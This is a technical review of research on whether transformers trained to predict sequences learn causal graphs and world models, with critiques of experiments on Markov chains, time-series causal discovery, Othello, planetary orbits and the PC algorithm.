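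The transition probabilities must change between sequences because a position can also attend to itself. In the chain with a correlation of 0.8, the same formula gives the position itself a push of 0.8, more than the parent's 0.64. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the transition probabilities average out to uniform over all sequences. Suppose that neighbours usually differ in half the sequences, so that they correlate at −0.8. The parent's push is still 0.64 in both halves. The position's own push is 0.8 in one half and −0.8 in the other, and the grandparent's is 0.51 and −0.51, so both average to zero. Variation between sequences thus helps to single out the cause, much as variation between hospitals did for invariant prediction.

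Nichani and colleagues also proved that the trained network predicts well when the transition probabilities are unlike those in training, as long as none is too close to zero. The network therefore passes a graph test and one kind of intervention test, in which the mechanism changes but the arrows stay the same.

The proof covers only graphs with at most one parent per position. It assumes a simplified transformer with two attention layers, in which most weights stay at zero and the layers are trained one after the other. It also assumes that the loss is averaged exactly over all possible sequences rather than estimated from a batch.

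Experiments suggest that the result holds more widely. The same pattern appeared when all the weights of a two-layer network were trained together. On 20 random graphs with 20 positions each, the average attention weight on the true parent was 0.837. In a more standard transformer, with feed-forward layers after attention, the average attention pattern also roughly matched the graph. However, positions without a parent sometimes attended to the first symbol in the sequence, so a graph read from the attention weights would include arrows that don't exist.

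### Several parents and changing graphs

When a position has several parents, one head is not enough. Nichani and colleagues designed a network with one head per parent, and trained networks with that many heads on three graphs, two with two parents per position and one with three. Training arrived at the designed arrangement on all three. They had to start from random weights, because identical heads receive identical gradients and stay identical. They left a proof for this case to future work.

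Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, proved that transformers can learn graphs whose nodes have several parents, using a training objective designed to find those parents. The main obstacle is head collapse, where several attention heads converge on the same parent and miss the others. The objective prevents this by tying each head to a different parent's influence on the child, which requires those influences to be distinguishable. With one version of the objective, the attention weights converge to the true graph. The proof shows that gradient descent can store such a graph in attention under this kind of objective, but not that it would do so when training on next-symbol prediction.

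Real text also differs from these tasks because the dependencies between words change from sentence to sentence. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Selective Induction Heads*, therefore kept the transition probabilities fixed and varied the graph. In each sequence, every symbol depends on the one *k* steps back, and the network has to infer *k* from the sequence. Transformers with three attention layers learned to do this, but attention-only networks with two layers could not.

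The team also built a three-layer network by hand that performed as well as the trained ones and had similar attention patterns. Its first layer computes how well each possible *k* explains each symbol, the second averages these results over the sequence, and the third copies the symbol from the best-supported distance. The weights of such a network contain all the candidate graphs and a procedure for choosing between them, and the choice appears only in the activations for a particular sequence.

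### Forecasting time series

The oldest way to infer causes from prediction in time series is Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. A series *X* Granger-causes a series *Y* if past values of *X* and *Y* together predict *Y* better than past values of *Y* alone. This definition concerns only prediction, so drawing conclusions about interventions requires further assumptions.

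The theorem of Wang and colleagues gives conditions under which the predictive and causal notions coincide. Under the four assumptions described at the start, such as no false links from hidden variables, series *j* directly affects series *i* after ℓ time steps exactly when

E[ (∂ log *p*(*X*ᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂*X*ⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)² ] > 0.

The expression measures how much the predicted distribution of *X*ᵢ at time *t* changes when one past value changes slightly. If *Y* at time *t* is 0.5 times the previous value of *X*, plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the measure for that value of *X* is 0.5² = 0.25. Given the direct causes, other past values don't affect the forecast, so their measure is 0. The measure for a direct cause must be above 0 because the assumptions rule out exact cancellation.

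In principle, this measure also detects a cause that changes only the spread of *Y*, which the classical Granger test misses. But the team trained its transformers with squared error, which fits only the average of *Y*, so the experiments don't have this advantage.

To extract a graph, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. Their version amounts to multiplying each input by a modified gradient. They averaged the size of the result over many time steps, then drew arrows to each series from its *k* highest-scoring past values.

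They compared this procedure with several established methods on simulated data. Among these, PCMCI repeatedly tests whether series are independent given others, while DYNOTEARS fits a sparse linear graph by optimisation. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found.

| Simulated data | Transformer | PCMCI | DYNOTEARS | Multivariate Granger test |
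|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 series | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Linear, 100 series | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Linear, effects up to 50 steps later | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.04 |
| Nonlinear, 10 series | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Nonlinear, 100 series | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Linear, 10 hidden variables | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Linear, five graphs in turn, a million steps | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.03 | not completed |

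(The nonlinear result for 10 series is for effects computed by small neural networks, with noise added afterwards. When the noise entered those networks together with the causes, PCMCI did slightly better than the transformer, at 0.62 to 0.58.)

The transformer's advantage is greatest on large nonlinear systems and on data whose causal graph changes over time. Its scores also improve with more data. When the data came from five graphs in turn, its F1 score rose from 0.30 at 50,000 time steps to 0.50 at a million. The transformer needed less data when it was given the period each measurement came from.

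However, the comparison gives the transformer an advantage. Its extraction procedure used *k* = 3, which matches the average number of direct causes the simulator gave each series, while PCMCI had to determine the number of arrows itself. In the linear data with 10 series, PCMCI found every true arrow, but nearly half of the arrows it drew were false. The version of PCMCI in the experiments also used a linear independence test, which is a handicap on nonlinear data.

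The Granger test's F1 scores are also hard to interpret because they may greatly understate how well it found which series affect which. The share of its arrows that were right was 0.20 when effects could take up to 5 steps, 0.10 for 10 steps, 0.04 for 25 and 0.02 for 50. Each share is one divided by the number of possible delays, as we would expect if the test found the right pairs of series but drew an arrow for every delay.

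The choice of *k* also affects the result for hidden variables, and it is enough to explain the transformer's drop from 0.95 to 0.60. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to the transformer's tendency to learn false links when variables are missing, but the procedure always draws 30 arrows, three into each of the 10 visible series. The reported scores imply that only about 13 true arrows remained between the visible series when there were 10 hidden variables. Even a perfect ranking would then have had a precision of 0.44. The transformer had exactly that precision and found every true arrow. DYNOTEARS, which could draw fewer arrows, scored 0.93.

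The results also depend less on the transformer than the paper's title suggests. A convolutional network, which combines neighbouring time steps through fixed filters, did about as well in many of the simulations. On CausalTime, a benchmark based on real air-quality, traffic and medical data, the team compared a small transformer with an even simpler two-layer network. They scored the strength of the predicted links by AUC, which does not require a value of *k*. The simpler network did better on air quality (0.91 to 0.87) and medical data (0.87 to 0.72), while the transformer did better on traffic (0.70 to 0.63).

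Depth affects where the graph can be found. Graphs based on attention weights were much more accurate for one-layer transformers than for deeper ones, whose weights revealed little. This fits the result of Nichani and colleagues, who found the graph in the first attention layer, before the network had mixed information from different positions.

### Independence in sequences of symbols

One can also test whether a network has learned the statistical facts that a causal discovery algorithm would need, without extracting a graph. For *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) trained transformers on sequences from mixtures of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each sequence in a mixture comes from one of several chains, and its source isn't labeled for the network.

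They tested for two properties. One was conditional independence, such as the fact that within a given chain, older symbols don't help predict the next one once we know the latest. The other was Markov exchangeability, which means that two sequences are equally probable if they start with the same symbol and contain the same transitions in a different order. For example, AABA and ABAA both start with A and contain the transitions AA, AB and BA once each.

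The transformers learned both properties by ranking which continuations are more probable, not by approximating the exact probabilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also proved that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from ordered sequences that satisfy standard assumptions. The transformers' rankings may be of limited use for this, however, because such algorithms rely on independence, an exact equality between probabilities that a correct ranking doesn't guarantee. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe their experiments as initial evidence that language models are suited to finding causal structure between symbols.

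### Reading a graph from a board game

The work described so far looked for a graph in networks trained from scratch on simulated data. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, proposed a way to extract a separate graph for each input to an existing transformer. The method treats the network's last attention layer as a linear SCM. In such a model, if *X* affects *Y* with a strength of 0.5 and *Y* affects *Z* with a strength of 0.4, then *X* has a total effect of 0.2 on *Z* even though no arrow joins them. The method interprets attention weights as total effects, computes the correlations they would imply, and tests which of these vanish once other variables are taken into account. In this example, the correlation between *X* and *Z* vanishes given *Y*, so the method leaves no arrow between them.

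In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) applied a modified version of the method to two networks that other researchers had trained on human games, one on about 132,000 games of Othello and the other on about 2.9 million games of chess. The networks learned only to predict the next move, with no information about the board or the rules. Each game has its own graph, in which the variables are the moves. In one Othello game, Black's second move was possible only because Black's first had turned over a particular disc, and the extracted graph contained an arrow between these two moves. It had no arrow from Black's first move to White's reply, which didn't depend on that move.

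The team tested the method on 1,000 sequences of random legal moves for each game, which look quite different from games played to win. They scored confidence in each extracted graph by how clearly the tests separated dependent pairs of moves from independent ones. The networks were more likely to produce a legal next move when the score was high. In Othello games of 15 to 22 moves, the difference in confidence between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant. With a score based on the raw attention weights alone, it was significant at only one of the lengths tested. Removing the heads with the lowest confidence scores also harmed the predictions less than removing those with the highest.

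This evidence is indirect because, apart from a few illustrated games, the team didn't compare the extracted graphs with the true dependences between moves, although one could derive many of them from Othello's rules. High confidence and legal moves could also have a common cause. For example, attention might be more sharply focused in positions that resemble the training games, where the network also predicts better.

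The theory behind the method also has a gap. To get from attention weights to correlations, Rohekar and colleagues assume that the contents being averaged behave like independent noise with equal variance, citing the central limit theorem. Under that theorem, sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, but this doesn't make the contents of different positions independent. Rohekar and colleagues themselves note that attention captures only associations, and that causal conclusions require further assumptions.

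### What the order of the data contributes

In all the experiments with masked transformers, the direction of the arrows comes from the order of the data. Mutual information is symmetric, so two neighbours in the binary chain are equally informative about each other. If we generated the chain from the last symbol to the first, the network would still learn arrows from earlier positions to later ones, and they would all be backwards.

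The assumption that causes come before their effects in a sequence is safe for measurements over time, as long as they are frequent enough to separate the two. It is less safe for text, which can mention an effect before its cause, as in "The road was wet because it had rained." An arrow between two words in a graph recovered from a transformer also describes how one word helps to predict another, which may have little to do with how rain affects roads.

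Temporal order also removes a major source of shortcuts. Unlike the hospital model that relied on the drug dose, a forecaster can't use effects of the value it is predicting, because they haven't happened yet. If the data include all of the target's direct causes, those causes together contain all the information the past holds about it. A prediction based on them is then as accurate as any prediction from the past can be, so ordinary training on prediction favours the causes.

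A hidden cause breaks this agreement. Suppose an unrecorded variable *H* takes a new random value at every step, and affects *X* one step later and *Y* two steps later:

- *X*ₜ := *H*ₜ₋₁ + noise of variance 1
- *Y*ₜ := *H*ₜ₋₂ + noise of variance 1

If *H* also has variance 1, the best forecast of *Y* is half of the previous value of *X*. So *X* Granger-causes *Y*, and a well-trained transformer's forecast is sensitive to *X*, but setting *X* from outside would leave *Y* unchanged. Wang and colleagues improved their results on data with hidden variables by passing the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a causal discovery algorithm that allows for such variables.

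The same example shows the limits of experimenting on the network. Wang and colleagues shifted each input by one standard deviation and found that the change in the forecast closely matched the relevance scores, which confirms that the scores describe the network accurately. But a network trained on *X* and *Y* would also change its forecast of *Y* if we raised the recorded value of *X*, so both the scores and the experiment would indicate an effect of *X* on *Y* that doesn't exist.

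## Whether good predictors model the process behind their data

A network that predicts accurately might contain a model of the process that produced its data, or many separate rules that happen to give the right predictions. Accuracy on familiar data can't distinguish the two, so researchers have looked for the process's states and rules in the network's activations, or trained the network on a new task that depends on those states and rules.

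### Probes and edited activations

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the board game Othello to develop a widely copied method for testing whether a predictor models the process behind its data. They trained an eight-layer transformer to continue records of games, which listed only the squares where the players had placed discs. After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the figure was still only 0.02% when the training data left out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

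Each move in Othello turns over opposing discs, so working out the board from the list of moves takes some calculation. The team trained probes to read the board from the network's activations, classifying every square as black, white or empty. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified about 1.7% of squares in the network's best layer, compared with roughly 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This comparison matters because even random activations carry some information about the input, and a flexible probe can do part of the calculation itself.

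To find out whether the network used this information, the team changed it. They picked a square, for example one with a white disc, and defined an altered board on which that disc was black. They then applied gradient descent to the activations instead of the parameters:

*x* ← *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the activations, α is the step size, and *L* is the probe's loss when the altered board counts as the correct answer. After enough steps, the probe's output matches the altered board, and the network finishes its calculation from the edited activations. Later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board, so the team edited the activations at the fourth layer and every layer after it.

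After the edit, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it made an average of 0.12 errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 for its predictions before the edit. On another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network therefore used the represented board to work out legal moves, even for boards that could not have occurred in training.

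Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did much worse, with errors on at least 20% of squares. But Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe can read the board if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't compute that combination. They could also edit the model's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the experiments to seven language models and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board.

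### Readable but unused

Without an edit, a successful probe can be misleading. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find the digit at position *D* of a number *N* written in base *B*, counting positions from 0 at the right. The answer is the remainder when ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ is divided by *B*, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, 255/16 is about 15.94, which rounds down to 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15.

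Three networks answered 99.83% of questions about new combinations of *N* and *B* correctly. Linear probes predicted the intermediate steps *B*^*D* (R² of 1.00) and *N*/*B*^*D* (R² of 0.96) from the activations at the position that holds *D*. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for. These results are consistent with the networks following the formula.

Darade and Thorat tested this by activation patching. While a network processed one problem, they replaced what the output positions received from the *D* position with what they would have received in another problem. If the output positions were using *N*/*B*^*D*, a replacement from a problem with a different *N* or *B* should have changed the answer, but it never did. A replacement from a problem with a different *D* switched the answer to that of the other problem 99.84% of the time. So the output positions received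 only *D* from the *D* position, even though *N*/*B*^*D* was also readable there.

A search for the connections the networks need found that *N*, *B* and *D* mostly reach the output positions separately and combine only there. How they combine is still unknown, so the networks may compute something like the formula at that stage. Probes could also read the intermediate quantities fairly well in untrained networks, in some cases almost as well as after training. Much of the probes' success therefore came from how a transformer mixes its inputs rather than from calculations the network had learned.

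### Learning causal models from text

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, applied probes and edits to causal models. They wanted to test Pearl's argument that networks trained to predict passively collected data can learn only associations. Their SCMs have four variables, and each variable is a sum of noise, a constant and the variables before it:

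*V*ⱼ := *U*ⱼ + *w*ⱼⱼ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*V*ᵢ, summed over *i* < *j*

The noise *U*ⱼ is Gaussian, and each of the ten weights *w* is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different SCMs. A weight of 0 between two variables means no arrow joins them.

The researchers described these SCMs in an artificial language with two kinds of sentence. A data sentence names an SCM with an arbitrary four-letter code, lists up to two interventions, and gives one random sample of the resulting values. An inference sentence gives one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation for each variable.

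For example, suppose *V*₁ affects *V*₂ with a weight of 1 and the constant for *V*₂ is 0. We observe *V*₁ = 1 and *V*₂ = 1.3, so the noise in *V*₂ must be 0.3. If *V*₁ had been −2, *V*₂ would have been −1.7. If the weight were 0 instead, *V*₂ would have stayed at 1.3. The same observations therefore lead to different answers in different SCMs, and the four-letter code contains no information about the weights.

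A 12-layer transformer learned to predict the next symbol of these sentences. For 1,000 of the SCMs, the training text contained only data sentences. On counterfactual questions about those 1,000, the network's predicted means were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for always answering with the overall average. The error was almost the same, 0.017, for SCMs whose training text included counterfactual answers. These answers are close to perfect, given that the language rounds numbers to one decimal place. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that the network combined the causal structures it had discovered with a general procedure for counterfactual inference.

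The network could learn from examples how to get from weights and observations to an answer, because its training text contained worked counterfactual answers for the other 58,049 SCMs. The arrows also always ran from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones, and there were no confounders. Once a learner has picked up this order, ordinary regression on observational data is enough to find the weights. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a network can learn the mechanisms of a new SCM and reason with them, but weaker evidence that it can work out which of two variables is the cause.

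The result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because interventional data determine counterfactuals if every SCM is linear with added noise, and the worked answers gave the network examples of what follows from that assumption.

Butkus and Kriegeskorte then trained linear probes to read the ten weights from the activations just after the four-letter code. The probe for the constant of *V*₁ was right for nearly every SCM it had not seen. For the other nine weights, accuracy in the best layer ranged from 50% to 77%, compared with 33% for guessing. The network must have had more information than this, because a wrong constant for *V*₄, the hardest weight to read, shifts the predicted mean of *V*₄ by at least 1 whenever the question doesn't give that variable's value. The missing information may be in a form that linear probes can't read, or the network may retrieve it only when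 it reaches the question, so a failed probe is as inconclusive as a successful one.

In one edit, the researchers used gradient descent to change the third layer's activations so that the probe's output for the weight from *V*₁ to *V*₂ went from 0 to 1. The network's answers changed to match those that are correct for an SCM with that arrow added. This is good evidence that the network uses what it represents about the SCM. It is puzzling that the edit worked so early in the network, though, because the third-layer probe for this weight was right for only 40% of new SCMs.

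### From orbits to forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. This describes the orbits accurately but doesn't explain what produces them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *F* is the force between two bodies, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns Newton's law.

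A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. When predicting one step ahead, it had a squared error about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast assuming the planets don't move.

The team then fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a small new dataset in which the correct output was the force on a planet. For our own solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then summarised its predictions using symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)),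 which doesn't include the distance.

For comparison, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. It predicted each force from the two most similar cases in the training data, and symbolic regression on its predictions recovered Newton's law every time. The fine-tuning data was therefore enough for a learner that already represented the right quantities to recover the law.

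The strange formulas need not describe anything the network computes. The search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, so when predictions have no simple pattern, it returns some odd combination of these. The formulas are evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but not that the network had learned five other laws.

The training data also contained practically no information about a planet's mass, and so about the size of the force on it. A planet's acceleration is *Gm*₂/*r*², where *m*₂ is the mass of the sun, so the planet's own mass has no effect on its path, and the simulation left out the pull of the planets on one another. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each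 body visibly moves the other. The formula from that network, *F* ∝ *m*₁/*e*^*r*, was still wrong, so missing information about mass can't be the whole explanation.

### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment tests for one quantity. Vafa and colleagues also designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others when several fit the data. If a network has learned to represent the state of a process, functions of that state should be the easiest for it to learn from a few examples.

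One of their test cases was a lattice, a row of up to five positions. A walker starts at position 1, and each symbol in a sequence means a step left, a step right or no movement. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test has three steps:

1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a dataset of 100 sequences labelled by the state they lead to.
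2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on this dataset and record its predictions for other sequences.
3. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all, and compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

The first measure, R-IB, is the inductive bias towards *respecting* state. It is high if a network makes the same prediction for sequences that lead to the same state. The second, D-IB, is the bias towards *distinguishing* state. It is high if the network tends to make different predictions for sequences that lead to different states. Both measures are necessary because a network that always predicted 1 would do perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. The scores below run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one. The LSTM, the other recurrent network and Mamba, a more recent design, all process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward.

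| Network, pretrained to predict the next symbol | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Before fine-tuning, the top prediction of each of these networks was legal every time on the lattice and at least 99% of the time in Othello. On the lattice, the scores were high with only a few positions and fell as the number grew. The transformer did worse than the other designs, which suggests that carrying a memory forward helps a network track a position.

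Vafa and colleagues propose that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. Many different Othello boards allow the same moves, and distinguishing them doesn't help a network that only has to predict legal moves. The scores support this, since the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones. When the team fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board, the network often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

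For orbits, the team used a version of the test designed for continuous quantities, whose labels were linear functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

The Othello scores are harder to interpret than the orbit results. D-IB treats two boards that differ by a single disc as no more alike than two that differ almost everywhere, so it penalises a network for generalising between similar boards. In the tables Vafa and colleagues provide, networks with better scores also transfer worse to new tasks about the board, such as judging which colour has more discs, although they report the opposite. They give the correlations with accuracy on three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without a sign, but calculating them from the tables for the ten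 trained and untrained networks gives these values with a minus sign. Pretraining lowered the transformer's D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62 and left its R-IB at about 0.70, yet raised its accuracy on the disc-counting task from 75% to 96%. Pretraining evidently taught the network something useful about the board that the two measures don't detect.

### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, set out to explain and fix the orbit network's failure. They first blamed the way it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of numbers. These lists were random at the start of training, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the lists with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as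 four blurred clouds of points. A network that represents positions this poorly can hardly calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

One remedy is to use fewer bins, and another is to give the network the coordinates directly as numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried numbers and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced this to errors that build up when a network takes its own predictions as input, so that the predicted planet soon falls into the sun or flies off into space. They prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from small errors. With the best amount of noise, numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins at every dataset size they tried.

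Newton's law still did not appear. When the network was given the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. Liu and colleagues conclude that this network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it, as Kepler might have done. When they limited the network to the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

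Newton's law explains why two positions are enough. If *r*ᵢ is the planet's position at step *i*, measured from the sun, Δ*t* is the time between steps and *M* is the mass of the sun, then for short steps

*r*ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2*r*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ₋₁ − (Δ*t*)² *GM* *r*ᵢ/|*r*ᵢ|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. With *GM* = 1, time steps of 0.2 and a distance of 1 from the sun, the bend is 0.04 per step. A network that is given only two positions has to calculate this bend in some form, and the bend is proportional to the force.

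The probe result is less impressive than it looks, because rearranging the formula gives the force as a weighted sum of the two input positions and the correct output. A linear probe can therefore read the force from any network that predicts well from two positions and still contains them in its activations. The simulation was also simpler than the original, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues' result shows that the choice of input affects which quantities a probe can read. But they relied on probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so we don't know whether the two-position network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

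The network with 100 positions predicted better over long horizons. With only two positions, small errors grow quickly. If each position has an independent error of size σ, continuing the motion in a straight line gives an error of √5σ, more than twice as large, while fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the noise. A developer who chose the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have chosen the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues obtained the force representation by limiting the network to two positions, which made its predictions worse, and they chose that limit because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two.

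The two networks should respond differently to an intervention. Suppose a rocket engine pushes the planet onto a new orbit. A network that calculates forces needs two positions from after the push, and can then predict as before. A network that fits one ellipse to its last 100 positions would mix the two orbits until all 100 positions came from the new one. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism will work in conditions far outside the training data.

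### Why the verdicts differ

Differences in the training data explain much of the disagreement. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained their network on text describing interventions on every SCM, including worked answers to the kind of question used in the test. Vafa and colleagues trained theirs only on undisturbed orbits, which it could predict without representing force as a separate quantity.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers on different tasks about the same world, a map of 5,075 real cities identified only by number. The seven tasks were geometric, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle between three. Networks trained on different single tasks represented the cities very differently, although they performed about equally well on their own tasks. Networks trained on two or three tasks had much more similar representations,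 even when they had no task in common. Training on varied tasks seems to leave fewer ways to succeed without representing the map.

But a network with a shared map did not always add new facts to it. Park took a network trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, using one task at a time. After learning the cities from questions about angles, the network could also use them to a significant extent in the other tasks, but after learning them from questions about distance, it could use them only for distance. A fine-tuning test can therefore give different results for the same network, depending on the task it uses.

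The tests also measure different things. Li and colleagues test whether an Othello network represents the board and uses it to choose legal moves. The inductive bias probe measures whether the network relies on the board when it learns something new, and a network can pass the first tests without doing this. Results from editing activations are therefore more relevant to understanding the network's present outputs, while results from fine-tuning are more relevant to reusing it in a new area of science.

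The same gap appears in agents with a component designed to be a world model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three such systems on simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They used each world model to predict many steps ahead from a known series of actions, and compared the predictions with the internal states that the agent inferred from what actually happened. Some agents that worked from camera images earned high rewards even though these predictions were poor after a few steps. The researchers also removed the parts of one system, TD-MPC2, that were trained to choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with the world model alone. Performance from images dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, so the other parts had been compensating for the inaccurate model.

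Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also showed how a probe can miss such a failure. They took a perfect simulator of the pole and cart and added noise to its predictions of the next state, but left its record of the current state intact. The current state could still be decoded perfectly with a probe, but the reward fell. These results don't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, because the theorem shows that a world model can be recovered from the choices of the agent as a whole, and that model may be outside the component that the designers call the world model.

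## Explicit causal discovery algorithms

A causal discovery algorithm takes a table of data, with a row for each case and a column for each variable, and returns a causal graph. With a network trained to predict, by contrast, researchers have to look for the graph using probes or fine-tuning. Causal discovery algorithms are still subject to the limits on what data can determine, so each family relies on assumptions that favour some graphs over others.

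### Testing for independence

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, infers the causal graph from tests of independence. It assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that no effects cancel exactly, an assumption called faithfulness.

Suppose we have records of whether a car's battery was flat (*B*), whether its tank was empty (*T*), whether it failed to start (*F*) and whether the driver was late for work (*L*). The true graph is *B* → *F* ← *T*, with another arrow *F* → *L*. PC has only the records, and proceeds as follows:

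1. Connect every pair of variables with a line, which gives six lines.
2. Test each pair for independence. Flat batteries and empty tanks are unrelated, so PC deletes the line *B*–*T*. The other five pairs are dependent.
3. Test the remaining pairs again while holding another variable fixed. Among cars that failed to start, drivers with flat batteries are late as often as the rest, and the same is true among cars that started. PC therefore deletes *B*–*L*, and *T*–*L* for the same reason. The lines *B*–*F*, *T*–*F* and *F*–*L* survive every test.
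4. Find the colliders. *B* and *T* both connect to *F* but not to each other. If *F* caused either of them, they would be dependent until PC held *F* fixed. They were independent without this, so the arrows must be *B* → *F* ← *T*.
5. Propagate the directions. If the last arrow were *L* → *F*, then *F* would also be a collider between *B* and *L*, which would be independent. They are not, so the arrow is *F* → *L*.

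PC found every direction here, but it often can't. Suppose we record dim headlights (*D*), an effect of the flat battery, instead of lateness. PC ends with the lines *D*–*B*, *B*–*F* and *F*–*T*, and again finds the collider *B* → *F* ← *T*. But *B* → *D* and *D* → *B* imply the same independences, so PC leaves that line without an arrowhead. Its output therefore represents a Markov equivalence class.

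A single wrong test can cause several errors in the graph. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, give an example with three variables, whose noise terms are independent and have variance 1:

- *X*₁ := *N*₁
- *X*₂ := *X*₁ + *N*₂
- *X*₃ := 2*X*₁ − *X*₂ + *N*₃

The true graph has an arrow from *X*₂ to *X*₃, but their covariance is zero because the effect of *X*₂ on *X*₃ cancels the correlation from their common cause *X*₁. If the noise is Gaussian, the two are independent and PC deletes the edge between them. It then mistakes *X*₁ for a collider and returns *X*₂ → *X*₁ ← *X*₃, with both arrows backwards.

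Exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients are drawn at random, but near-cancellation has a positive probability, and it leaves a dependence so weak that it looks like independence in a limited sample. Kugler and colleagues cite earlier proofs that no sample size is large enough for every faithful model, and that nearly unfaithful models become much more common as graphs gain variables and arrows.

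### Searching for the best score

Score-based methods give every graph a number and look for the highest. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in one form is

log-likelihood − (*k*/2) log *n*,

where *k* is the number of parameters and *n* the number of cases. The first term rewards fit, and the second penalises extra arrows. For a linear Gaussian model and 1,000 cases, one more arrow costs about 3.5 points. It raises the score only if it reduces the unexplained variance of the variable it points to by more than about 0.7%.

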